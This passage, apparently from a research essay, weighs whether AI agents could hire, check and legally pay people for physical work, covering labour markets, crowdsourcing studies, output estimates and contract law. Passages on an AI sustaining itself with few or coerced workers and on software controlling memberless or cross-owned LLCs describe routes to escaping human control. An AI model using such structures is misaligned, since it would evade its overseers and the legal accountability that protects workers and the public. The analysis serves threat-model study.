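The elasticity of 0.1 on Mechanical Turk is probably so far below the "highly elastic" supply of drivers because workers there gain less by responding to higher pay. Normally, a single customer, as in the Mechanical Turk estimate, should face a higher elasticity than a whole market, since it can take workers from other customers. But someone who picks an 11-cent task over a 10-cent one gains only a cent, which is hardly worth the effort of comparing them. Dube and colleagues mention this effort as a possible cause of the low elasticity, along with workers' different tastes in tasks. A driver who makes $20 an hour and works 30 hours a week would gain $60 a week from a 10 per cent rise, at least until other drivers join.

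How many people accept an offer also depends on how long they have to respond. The Mechanical Turk figures measure who takes a task while it is posted, often for only hours or less. Uber drivers had two months to change their hours or sign up. Sokolova and Sorensen's estimates mostly concern ordinary jobs, where a better offer can be worth thousands of dollars a year but the worker has to apply, give notice and perhaps move house.

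An agent that needs more people for tiny tasks would therefore do better to post the tasks more widely, or wait, than to raise the pay by a few cents. If it needs couriers or drivers for several months, higher pay should attract them. We can't learn much about hiring electricians from this evidence, because training one takes longer than eight weeks.

### Large hiring drives

On 16 March 2020, as Americans began staying at home, Amazon announced that it would hire 100,000 people for its US warehouses and deliveries. By 13 April it had filled those jobs and announced another 75,000. Over the year its worldwide workforce grew from 798,000 to about 1.3 million, or by nearly 1,400 people a day, not counting its delivery contractors' drivers.

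Amazon added $2 an hour to its US starting wage of $15 that spring. The raise is a poor basis for estimating how much hiring responds to pay, because US unemployment rose from 3.5 per cent in February to nearly 15 per cent in April. Many of the recruits had just lost other jobs and would presumably have come for $15.

Amazon found it harder to keep people than to hire them. The New York Times reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly workers was about 150 per cent a year, so the company had to hire about 150 people a year to keep 100 posts filled. In 2022 Recode published an internal forecast that Amazon could run out of people to hire for its US warehouses by 2024 if it didn't change its practices. Amazon did not stop hiring in 2024, but the forecast is a warning that even for simple work, a large enough employer can run out of people within driving distance who are willing to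 try the job.

The US government hired even faster for its 2010 census. It added 411,000 temporary workers in May, which brought the total number of temporary census workers to 564,000. Most visited households that had not returned the form and asked a standard list of questions, work they could learn in a few days. But the Census Bureau had spent more than a year finding applicants and opened almost 500 local offices. For the next census, it added 238,000 people in August 2020.

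These cases are good evidence that an employer can hire several hundred thousand people for simple work within months. They are weaker evidence that an unknown buyer with no offices or managers could do the same, because both employers were already familiar to applicants and hired while unemployment was high. Some people would also refuse to work for an AI agent.

### When electricians hold up computing

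The United States has around 800,000 electricians, and data centre construction has made them harder to find. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, a builders' trade association, 92 per cent of firms said they had trouble filling jobs, and 45 per cent said that shortages of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. Associated Builders and Contractors, another trade association, estimated in January 2026 that the construction industry needed about 349,000 more workers that year.

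Such associations lobby for training money and work visas, so they have an interest in reporting shortages. An employer that says it can't find an electrician may also mean that it can't find one for the pay it wants to offer. But the companies that buy data centres complain of shortages too. In 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said a lack of electricians was the biggest problem slowing the expansion of data centres in the country. That October, OpenAI told the White House that its US building plans for the next five years would require about 20 per cent of the existing workforce in trades such as electrical work, ironwork and plumbing.

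The most direct evidence of a delay is Bloomberg's December 2025 report that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle disputed the report, saying that no site it needed for its contracts was late.

Higher pay attracts people to these sites. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that workers who moved to data-centre projects often got 25 to 30 per cent more. But most came from other building work, so contractors building a hospital or a housing scheme, for example, then have to look for replacements.

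Hiring more people requires a smaller pay rise if there is more time to do it. If the elasticity for a whole trade is 0.5 over a few months, hiring 20 per cent more people would require 44 per cent higher pay for everyone in the trade. Over five years, new apprentices could qualify and the elasticity might be 2, so pay would rise by about 10 per cent. Both elasticities are guesses. An agent with a five-year plan could pay to train electricians, but one with a deadline next spring would have to hire them away from other employers.

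A shortage of electricians can cause a shortage of computing, because chips are of little use without a powered building. This complicates the comparison between labour and chips. An agent that couldn't rent enough chips and tried to hire people to build a data centre would find that chip owners had already hired the electricians it needed.

### How many people an AI-run economy would need

An AI system could hire more people for skilled work if it supplied the knowledge and needed them only for physical labour. In the Asterisk discussion, Ajeya Cotra of METR imagines people doing unskilled physical work while wearing head cameras and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. She asks how many such people an AI population would need to sustain itself. She proposes this as an easier milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which AI systems and their robots could mine, build chips and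 run power plants without people. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty.

Lee accepts that an economy run through earpieces might be possible a decade or more earlier, but not Cotra's suggestion of a thousand people, and he first says tens of millions. Cotra explains that she means thousands of people doing odd jobs alongside millions of robots, as people do in highly automated factories now. Lee still thinks this is far too few people, but he becomes less sure of his own number and says it might be millions or hundreds of millions.

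He argues mainly from geography. People all over the world mine, cut timber, climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables. A robot might do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there for the remaining 1 per cent. Suppose 1,000 remote sites each need a person for 1 per cent of an eight-hour shift, or about five minutes. That adds up to ten full-time jobs, but if a fault can't wait for someone to travel, the sites need 1,000 people, and several times as many if the sites run day and night.

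Cotra could reply that the AI would redesign the sites so that faults didn't need immediate repair, or keep spare robots at each one. An economy that existed to run AI systems could also do without much of what people now buy, though it would still have to feed its workers. Lee also has a good argument against a very low estimate of how many people the AI would need. If a thousand human bodies were enough, the AI could use a small fleet of unreliable robots and keep repairing them.

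They also disagree about how much an AI can achieve by instructing workers through an earpiece. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of the knowledge belongs to individual workers, such as which setting stops a particular machine from going wrong. An AI would have to learn this before it could tell a newcomer what to do. Cotra expects AI systems to learn it, either because companies find it profitable to train them on it or through trial and error.

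Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Neither has counted them, and Cotra would like someone to do so across the whole chain of production. Thirty million people would be less than 1 per cent of the world's workforce, and paying them the world's average labour income of about $16,000 a year would cost nearly $500 billion a year.

Those people work for mines, power companies, chip makers and builders, and AI companies benefit from their work by paying those firms, so nobody had to recruit them all for a single project. An AI that still needed tens of millions of people would have to keep most of these firms and their customers in business, which would be very hard to do in secret. Cotra worries about the number falling to thousands or hundreds, because a small group of willing or coerced people might then be enough.

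## Joining the work of strangers into one project

A few hundred hired people will not build much unless somebody divides up the work, checks it and fits the results together. In most companies managers do this, helped by staff who know each other's habits. The hiring argument depends on an agent being able to do it with people who have never met and may each have a separate contract.

### Why companies employ people

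In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist when an entrepreneur could buy each piece of work on the market. He answered that every purchase has added costs, because the buyer must find out prices and negotiate terms. An employment contract replaces many small deals with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. Coase thought a firm would grow until organising one more job internally cost as much as buying it from outside.

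This seems to favour an AI agent, since software can draft and negotiate contracts very cheaply. If a human buyer who earns $40 an hour spends half an hour on each of 1,000 small contracts, the negotiating costs $20,000. An agent might do it for a small fraction of that. But the worker also has transaction costs. A worker who needs 15 minutes to read an offer and ask questions before a 30-minute errand will want to be paid for 45 minutes.

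The agent also has to find out who would take the job, and for how much. A reader commenting on the podcast page for Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that this may be hard even for a far more capable AI. Such an AI could work out what making a table requires without asking a carpenter, but it might not be able to work out how willing a particular person is to dig trenches.

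Oliver Williamson, a later economist, explained why some work stays inside firms even when negotiating is easy. He emphasised asset specificity, which is high when an investment is worth much more in one business relationship than in any other. Suppose a workshop pays $30,000 for a mould that fits only the agent's part. The agent could then demand a lower price, because the workshop can't use the mould for anyone else. The workshop could also raise its price just before the agent's deadline. Long contracts or common ownership protect both sides. An electrician who has spent two months learning one building's wiring also has bargaining power, because a replacement would need weeks to catch up. Buying task by task therefore works well for couriers and bricks, but less well as a project becomes more unusual.

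People who share the proceeds of joint work may also put in too little effort. Suppose ten people put up a frame together, and the agent can see only whether it stands. If they share its value equally, someone whose extra effort adds $100 receives $10 of it. A worker who would need at least $30 to make that effort won't make it, although the team as a whole would gain $70. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows that, when nobody can observe individual effort, a team generally can't solve this by dividing all of its output differently.

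An outsider with money can, at least in theory, discourage slacking among ten people building a frame by paying everyone in full if the result meets a target and nothing if it doesn't. Each worker who slacks then risks losing a whole wage. An agent could make this offer without watching anyone work. However, one careless worker or a storm could cost all ten their pay, so they would want a high wage to accept. They would also have to trust the buyer to judge the frame fairly, since the buyer would save ten wages by calling it slightly crooked.

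### Checking work from a distance

The agent can avoid these group contracts if it can check each piece of work separately. *CommuniSense* (2015), which collected reports of road hazards in Nairobi, had to verify that a photograph showed the reported hazard and that the reported location was correct. It had other people judge the photographs, and it notes that people working for money may do only enough to get paid.

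The table gives rough costs for checks on a $40 job. They are illustrative, not market prices.

| Check | What it can catch | How it can fail | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Missing or plainly bad work | Staged or old picture; hidden faults | $1–2 of the worker's time |
| Location data | A worker who never went | Faked position; says nothing about quality | A few cents |
| Another worker on the same task | Reports that disagree | Both make the same mistake | $40 |
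| Visit by an inspector | Faults that need skill or touch to find | Delay; a dishonest inspector | $50–300 |
| Payment on approval | Work that never arrives | Workers distrust the buyer | About $4 |

The last figure assumes the worker expects one customer in ten to refuse payment unfairly. To earn $40 on average, the worker must then charge $40 / 0.9, or $44.44. A buyer with no reputation would probably have to pay more.

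An agent can save money by inspecting only some jobs. If a visit costs $100 and the agent inspects one job in ten, the average cost is $10 a job. But if a worker can save $30 worth of effort by faking the job, a 10 per cent chance of getting caught deters this only if the worker would lose more than $300. Losing the $40 fee isn't enough, so the worker must also value future jobs from the same buyer or a good rating on the platform. Random checks are therefore more effective on people the agent hires repeatedly, and hiring them repeatedly makes the arrangement more like ordinary employment.

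Some work also has to be inspected at a particular stage. For example, wiring has to be checked before a builder closes up the wall, because a photograph taken afterward can't show whether the wiring is right.

### A project of a hundred steps

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) models production as a series of tasks in which a mistake in any one can spoil the result. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed.

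Suppose a project has 100 necessary steps, each done by a different worker. If each worker has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing the step correctly, the project's chance of success is 0.95^100, or 0.6 per cent. Raising each worker's chance to 99 per cent raises the project's chance to 37 per cent, about 62 times as high.

Suppose each step costs $50, so that an unchecked project costs $5,000. At 95 per cent, the agent would need 169 attempts on average to get one success, which would cost around $845,000. It would do much better to pay $10 for a check after each attempt at a step and have the worker redo whatever fails. If the check catches a share c of mistakes and never rejects good work, a step that passes is correct with probability:

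0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − c))

When c is 0.9, this is 99.5 per cent. The agent could also hire several people for the same step. The next table compares these methods for workers who are right 95 per cent of the time.

| Method | Chance that the project succeeds | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.6% | $5,000 |
| Checks that catch half of mistakes | 7% | $6,150 |
| Checks that catch 90% | 59% | $6,280 |
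| Checks that catch 99% | 95% | $6,310 |
| Two workers per step, if the agent can always tell which one is right | 78% | $10,000 plus the cost of telling |
| Three workers per step, with the majority deciding | 48% | $15,000 |

Good checks are much cheaper than duplicate workers, and the share of mistakes a check catches matters far more than small differences in its cost. If workers get each step right 99 per cent of the time and checks catch 90 per cent of their mistakes, the project's chance of success rises to 90 per cent. The agent should therefore pay well for careful people. But other employers want them too, and Kremer predicts that workers who make few mistakes will work together, because each is worth more alongside other careful people. A company that has employed someone for years also knows more about that person's mistakes than an agent reading a profile.

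According to *O-Ring Theory*, an encyclopedia entry, the model assumes that several low-skill workers can't replace one high-skill worker. This assumption is too strict for tasks that people can repeat and compare, such as counting stock, but it fits a weld or a cut in expensive metal, where a failed first attempt can ruin the material. Redoing a step also takes time.

The assumption that an error at any step ruins the result exaggerates the danger for most projects. If only ten of the hundred steps could ruin it, the chance of success without checks would be 60 per cent. However, mistakes are often not independent. If the agent's instructions contain a wrong measurement, all three workers who receive them will make the same mistake, and a majority vote will confirm it.

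### What written instructions leave out

Even correct instructions may be incomplete. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines how scientists in different laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. The sociologist Harry Collins later reported in a 1985 book, quoted in *Collins*, an online introduction to his work, that no scientist built a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had all learned something essential through personal contact and discussion, and no one succeeded with only a middleman as an informant.

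These were trained physicists with suitable equipment. But the laser could fail because of a detail such as an electrical lead being too long, and someone who had built the laser might not think to mention such details. Collins (2001) calls this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge or abilities that people can pass on in person but have not put, or cannot put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions.

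An agent that has read about a machine but never built one is in much the same position as the middleman. It could hire somebody who has built the machine to train the others, which is probably the best solution if such a person is available. It could also watch through the workers' cameras and learn from failed attempts, but these would use up materials and time. Shelf-stacking and parcel delivery require little tacit knowledge. The 1974 study gives serious reason for concern about specialised work, but it covered laser builders, so we can't infer from it how much a typical building site or workshop depends on tacit knowledge.

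### Four thousand strangers looking for balloons

Strangers can organise quickly when the task suits them. On 5 December 2009 DARPA, a US military research agency, put up ten red weather balloons at secret locations across the mainland United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did so in 8 hours and 52 minutes, although it had heard of the contest only a few days earlier.

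*Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. It allotted $4,000 to each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder $1,000, that person's recruiter $500, and so on. These payments add up to less than $4,000 however long the chain is, so the team could not overspend. People could also earn more by recruiting friends, whereas a reward for finders alone would have made every friend a competitor.

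The scheme had a known weakness: a finder could invent two extra people, place them in the chain, and collect $3,500 ($2,000 + $1,000 + $500). Pickard and colleagues saw no successful attempt at this, perhaps because the contest was so short. An agent that used the same scheme for months should expect some attempts to succeed.

Recruitment also didn't spread by itself for long. Each recruit brought in 0.8 others on average, counting those who recruited nobody, and at that rate a chain reaches about 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 people on average before it dies out. The team grew large because it had 845 separate chains, including one with 602 people. It also had MIT's name and newspaper coverage of the contest.

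Checking the reports took most of the effort. According to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, the team received more than 200 reports, but only 30 to 40 were accurate. Some false ones came with doctored photographs, and *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013) mentions pictures of people disguised as DARPA officials. The team compared each sender's internet address with the claimed location. It also noticed that honest people described the same spot in slightly different words, while false reports of the same spot tended to be identical. Many fake pictures lacked the DARPA banner, which the agency had not announced beforehand.

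Other teams checked reports in ways that took more labour. The Georgia Tech Research Institute team, which found nine balloons, spoke to the people who reported them or phoned nearby shops. A group of universities sent observers to some sites. It had also signed up observers in advance, but only a handful took part on the day, and they found one balloon.

The contest was nearly the opposite of the 100-step project, because one honest report was enough to find a balloon and a hundred false ones did no lasting harm. DARPA also gave teams a perfect final check by telling them which guesses were right. An error rate above 80 per cent was only a nuisance here, though it would be hopeless in construction.

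In 2011 DARPA set a harder problem, asking teams to reassemble shredded documents. A team at the University of California, San Diego, let online volunteers work on a shared puzzle, and attackers repeatedly undid their progress. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020), in *Impossible by Conventional Means*, report that the team had the best crowdsourced solution but failed to finish, partly because of these attacks. *Trustworthiness in Enterprise Crowdsourcing* (2018) attributes the sabotage to a single rogue worker, while *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* describes coordinated attacks overnight. In either case, taking a puzzle apart is much easier than putting it together. The damage is harder to undo in a physical project, because a wall that somebody has knocked down can't be restored from a saved copy as a digital puzzle can.

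Rutherford and colleagues found sabotage again in a 2012 contest to locate five people in five cities, where attackers also impersonated the winning team online. These were public contests with rivals and pranksters, so an agent that hired people privately would probably face fewer attacks, but it would still need to limit the damage any one worker could do.

### Temporary organisations of experts

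In more complicated work, people depend on each other's results. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) tested whether freelancers hired online could do such work if software gave them roles, teams and managers. The model was a film crew, whose members may never have met but know what a camera operator or an electrician does.

Three leaders from outside the research team each had a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted an app for ambulance crews to send reports ahead to a hospital. A group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game with its own app. An employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning client workshops.

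The software, called Foundry, showed each worker's role and tasks, and how those tasks depended on other people's. Anyone could copy the plan, change it and ask the next person up the hierarchy to approve the change. When a leader created a new role, Foundry emailed suitable freelancers on the platform Upwork. The first qualified person to respond had ten minutes to read the details and accept.

All three projects met their goals, and outside experts judged the products to be of at least average quality. In total, 93 workers in 24 teams completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. The total cost was $89,445, or about $27 per hour worked. Automatic hiring took a median of 14 minutes, while leaders who chose people themselves took 15 hours. The fast hires were possible only because candidates had already done a test task of one to three hours, which an expert had reviewed.

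Plans kept changing after work began. Foundry recorded 566 requests to change the plan, of which the leaders made only 9.4 per cent, team leads 68.2 per cent and other workers the rest. When the game makers had a dozen poets write verses for the cards, the tone varied, so they hired another poet to make the verses consistent. When the medical student needed advice on US privacy law and couldn't find anyone suitable on Upwork, a security engineer in Cairo learned the rules for him. An agent that only let hired people carry out a fixed plan would have missed most of these corrections.

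The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether an ordinary company would have done better or worse. Researchers helped the leaders use the software, and the Accenture team cut its goals when time and money ran short. Valentine and colleagues say that the skill of new recruits was unpredictable, and that strangers work less well together than familiar teams. The leaders kept rehiring people who already knew the project. Coase and Williamson would have expected this, since rehiring someone avoided introducing a new person to the work and kept knowledge that was useful mainly on that project.

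Nearly all of the work was digital. Somebody who disliked a design could replace the file, and time zones mattered more than distance. The card game involved some physical work, such as sending out test decks and organising game nights, but nothing like installing machinery. Slides by Michael Bernstein, one of the paper's authors, quote the legal scholar Yochai Benkler on what limits projects that people produce together (Bernstein 2017). In Benkler's view, total size matters less than whether the work splits into independent parts, how small they are, and how hard they are to put together. Physical parts are often harder to put together, because they have to be in the same place, in the right order and within a few millimetres of the right size.

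### Software that already manages people

An agent could assign work using methods that companies already use. Ride-hailing apps match drivers with tens of millions of trips a day without a human dispatcher. Scanners in Amazon's warehouses record how fast people work. The Verge reported in 2019 that the company's system could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although supervisors could override it. An OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, published in 2025, found that about 90 per cent of US firms used at least one kind of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure averaged 79 per cent in the four European countries and was 40 per cent in Japan.

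These figures include quite simple tools, such as programs that set working hours, and people in the firm usually decide how the tools are used. Rides and warehouse tasks are also easy to standardise. A late driver spoils only one trip, whereas a late concrete delivery can stop a whole building site. The systems are therefore strong evidence that software can direct very many people, but weaker evidence that it can get them to build something together. The AI shop manager Luna had only two full-time workers and still had trouble scheduling them, though this partly reflects mistakes particular to that system.

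AI can also improve how people do their work. Deloitte, a consultancy, cites research in which customer service staff were 15 per cent more productive on average, and the least experienced 34 per cent, when an AI system suggested what good colleagues would have said. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, a forum post on several such studies, argues that AI helps people most when its knowledge far exceeds theirs, and helps experts little or not at all. That is encouraging for an agent that hires beginners. But this research is about desk work, where the system receives everything the worker types. A camera on a plumber's head would miss more of what matters, such as how tight a joint feels.

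### Could AI direction raise physical output tenfold?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect much larger gains from more advanced AI. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, they estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise total physical output about tenfold. They imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones and getting constant advice from AI systems. These systems would also redesign factories and coordinate large projects.

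They multiply a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for additional manual workers, and get 12, which they round to about 10. Each factor has a different basis, and so different weaknesses.

The estimates for individual workers come from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one study, output had a standard deviation of about 20 per cent of the average. If output is normally distributed, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times according to another study. Only about one worker in 740 is that good, so if AI doubled the average worker's output, that worker would be slightly better than the best of several hundred today.

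David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, objected that the answer depends on assuming that productivity is normally distributed. If it has a fat tail instead, a few workers may be many times as productive as the average, and the possible gain is larger. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that studies usually find that output is normally distributed, and find clearly unequal distributions only in fairly elite knowledge work. He accepted that the studies might miss things such as effects on team morale. Manheim answered that counting dishes or parts leaves out consistency and quality, but said he had no evidence of fat tails among manual workers.

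The evidence behind Todd's reply suggests somewhat larger differences in productivity than Davidson and Hadshar's calculation. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reports that in many ordinary jobs the top 10 per cent of workers produce about a quarter of all output, or 2.5 times the average each. In a normal distribution with Davidson and Hadshar's spread, the top tenth would produce only about 14 or 15 per cent. A factor of 2 therefore doesn't depend on extreme talent, though many of those ordinary jobs may not be manual.

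Manheim's point about quality also applies to some extent to long projects. In the 100-step example, workers who are right 99 per cent of the time complete only 4 per cent more steps correctly than those who are right 95 per cent of the time, but they finish 62 times as many projects. However, better checks can achieve much of the same gain with average workers, so including that gain in both the worker factor and the organisation factor would count it twice.

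The factor of 3 for organisation is the largest, and it assumes that an agent can organise the strangers it hires, which has yet to be shown. The factor is based on differences in productivity between firms. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that a firm two standard deviations above the average is between 1.7 and 3.7 times as productive as the average firm. But good firms may also have better workers, customers or locations, which advice cannot provide. In an experiment that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2013, months of free management consulting raised productivity at Indian textile plants by 17 per cent in the first year. An AI that watched every machine might do far better than visiting consultants, but a factor of 3 would require a 200 per cent increase.

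Doubling the number of manual workers would require one person willing and able to switch from another job for every current manual worker. That may be possible in some rich countries, but most workers worldwide do manual work. This gain would also come only if AI had made much office work unnecessary, so an agent hiring people today couldn't count on it.

Even if all three factors are right, equipment limits the total. Twice as many workers, each twice as productive, amount to four times the labour. The production functions introduced earlier show what that adds when the number of machines stays the same:

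| | Davidson and Hadshar | Cobb-Douglas | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of four times the labour | 4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Effect of better organisation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total increase in output | 12 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

With a factor of 1.7 for organisation, the bottom of their range, output would rise between 2.5 and 3.9 times. If the factor were 3 and the extra people worked a second shift in workshops that now close at night, output would rise between eight and nine times, which is quite close to the original estimate.

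The tenfold figure is therefore near the top of what seems possible with today's machines. Reaching it would require far more capable AI, a great many people changing jobs, and control over how existing firms run. An agent that hires strangers one by one gets little of the gain from organisation, because other people own the factories and decide how to run them.

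## Who answers in law when software hires people

An electrician who takes a job from an AI agent has a customer, but it can't be the software. In *How to Sue a Robot*, Michalski (2018) explains that robots are property in US law and that nobody can sue one. Programs are also property that nobody can sue, and they can't own money or make contracts for themselves. The fifth premise of the hiring argument is that an agent can lawfully contract and pay anyway, or escape the consequences of doing so unlawfully.

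Suppose an agent that works for a small software company needs a new electrical circuit in a rented server room. It emails an electrician, who agrees to install the circuit for $800. Somebody must owe the $800, hold the account it comes from, deal with the tax, insure the electrician, get the permit and pay if the wiring starts a fire.

### Whom the contract binds

In law, an agent is somebody who acts for a principal and can commit that principal to contracts with others. Both must be persons, as Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and it can't be a legal principal for the people it hires.

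US law mostly avoids the problem by treating software as its user's tool. The main source is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for states to adopt. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has a similar statute, and the federal E-SIGN Act applies nationwide.

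Under section 14 of the model law, which the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* reproduces, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or looked at the terms. A program and a person can also form one, so the electrician's emails with the agent are enough to form a contract.

Section 14 establishes that a contract exists. Who has to honour it depends on section 9, which attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters' comments extend this to acts of the person's electronic agent, so the software company owes the $800 even if nobody there read the emails. Section 10 usually lets the electrician cancel if he types $80 by mistake, the program gives him no chance to correct it, and he reports the error promptly.

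All these rules assume that somebody is using the software. The drafters foresaw autonomous programs and suggested that courts could interpret "electronic agent" to include them, but they did not explain whom a contract would bind if a program had no user. Under the E-SIGN Act, too, a contract made through an electronic agent depends on whether the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

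### Names on the account, the payroll and the permit

When a company opens an account, US banks must identify at least one individual who runs it and any individual who owns 25 per cent or more. The company also needs a tax number to run a payroll, and the application for that number must name a responsible individual. The agent can then pay with the company's account or card, much as GPT-4 used a TaskRabbit account that researchers had set up.

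A software agent can hold cryptocurrency without a bank. But an electrician it hires has to be willing to accept it, and the exchange where he converts it to dollars will normally check his identity.

If the electrician is an independent contractor, the company normally withholds no tax from his $800. From 2026, it has to report such payments to the tax authority only if they reach $2,000 in a year. He carries his own insurance and holds the trade licence. In many places the job needs a permit, and the application usually identifies the contractor and the property. The landlord will want to know about the work, and an inspector may visit. Even this small job can leave several records that lead back to the company.

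The company has many more duties when it employs someone directly. An electrician paid $40 an hour for a 40-hour week earns $1,600. The company's share of the main payroll taxes is 7.65 per cent, or $122. Insurance against injuries at work might cost less than $1 per $100 of wages for a clerk but more than $10 for a roofer. At $5 per $100, it would add $80 for the electrician, bringing taxes and insurance together to about 13 per cent of the wage. The company also has to withhold the worker's own taxes and send them to the government.

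| Duty in the United States | Direct employee | Independent contractor | Staffing firm's worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding income tax | The company | Usually nobody; the contractor pays the tax | The staffing firm |
| Insurance for injuries at work | The company | The contractor | Usually the staffing firm |
| Contractor's licence, if the work needs one | The company | The contractor | Usually the client |
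| Safety at the site | The company | The contractor and whoever controls the site | The staffing firm and the client |

A staffing firm takes over the payroll and most of the insurance for a fee, but it still needs an identifiable client. It commonly pays workers each week and waits a month or more for the client's money, so it checks whether the client is likely to pay. An agent could avoid the credit check by paying in advance, but the firm would still have to know where its workers were going, what they would do there and who was responsible for the site. A contractor has similar reasons to ask. Either could accept an order placed by software, as long as there is a company behind it.

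### How close supervision creates an employer

Courts and agencies decide whether a worker is an independent contractor by looking at the actual relationship, not at what the worker is called. One of the main factors is how much control the customer has over the work. California's usual test is stricter than most. A business has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. The electrician passes easily, since he decides how to run the cable and has other customers.

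If someone wore a camera and followed an AI system's directions through an earpiece, the system would decide where they stood, which tool they picked up and when they stopped. That is far more control than most employers have. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of a tenfold rise in physical output depends on this kind of constant guidance. An agent that managed strangers closely enough to get those gains would therefore probably make its owner their employer, responsible for taxes, insurance and the minimum wage.

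The EU has gone further with rules written for software that manages people. Its Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that gig workers are employees if the facts point to direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, and they may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Only a human may suspend a worker's account or end the contract, and workers can ask for an explanation and a human review.

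Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. They often miss such deadlines, and a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until the country has acted. The rules define a platform as a service that organises people's work at a customer's request with the help of automated systems. RentAHuman might qualify if it operated in the EU, depending on how much it organises the work. A company whose agent hired a hundred people for the company's own project probably would not. EU data-protection law, however, restricts any business from making important decisions by software alone.

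California's governor vetoed a bill on automated management in October 2025, but in September 2026 the state banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Complying with such a rule takes a company with staff a modest amount of time. If it dismissed 20 people a week and a manager spent half an hour on each case, the reviews would take ten hours a week. A rule about firing also has little effect on one-hour errands, because the job ends without a firing and the agent can choose not to book that person again.

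### Companies that software could run

The duties described so far fall on a company with people in charge, but Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that software could use a company with nobody in charge. He relies mainly on the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form. Its owners, called members, generally don't have to pay its debts, and they can write almost any rules into a private operating agreement.

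*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) describes how to put a program in control of a company. A founder registers an LLC, becomes its only member, and gives it an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. The founder then transfers the program and any equipment to the company and resigns. The program is still not a legal person, but it now makes decisions for a company that is one and can own property, sign contracts and go to court.

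Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects to the founder's resignation. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he argues that a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also argues that New York law and the uniform law that many other states have copied require members or managers to run the company. Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute lets an LLC exist temporarily without members. The limit is 180 days unless the operating agreement sets a different period. Nevada has a similar provision, according to FindLaw.

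Bayern is probably right that an LLC can survive for a while without members, but it is much less certain that a court would accept an operating agreement setting that period at a thousand years. Legislators most likely meant to give a family or business partner time to replace a member who had died. Bayern answers that business law has accepted odd structures before. Lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole, and it is now routine.

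Bayern also describes methods that don't require a company with no members. A founder can create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Each company then has a member, but no human being owns either. Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. In his example, an LLC has 1,000 members scattered around the country, and any change needs the agreement of 990, so 11 refusals can block it. The founder pays 20 members to vote no every time.

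If one state accepted any of these arrangements, other states would probably recognise the company too, because US courts apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Bayern (2019) claimed on an Oxford law blog that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such entities. That claim is less true outside the United States. Bayern, Burri and colleagues report in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that most German scholars think a memberless company can exist only until somebody winds it up. German companies of this type also need a human managing director, and a British company needs at least one human director.

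### What a company adds to a program

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes on memberless companies but accepts that the two LLCs that own each other would work. He worries mainly about what software could do with them. A program without a company can extort payment in cryptocurrency, but it can't lease a building, open a bank account or sue someone who cheats it. It could invent a human identity, but that requires fraud, and business partners eventually expect to meet the same person again. A company can send a different employee to each meeting without anyone finding it strange.

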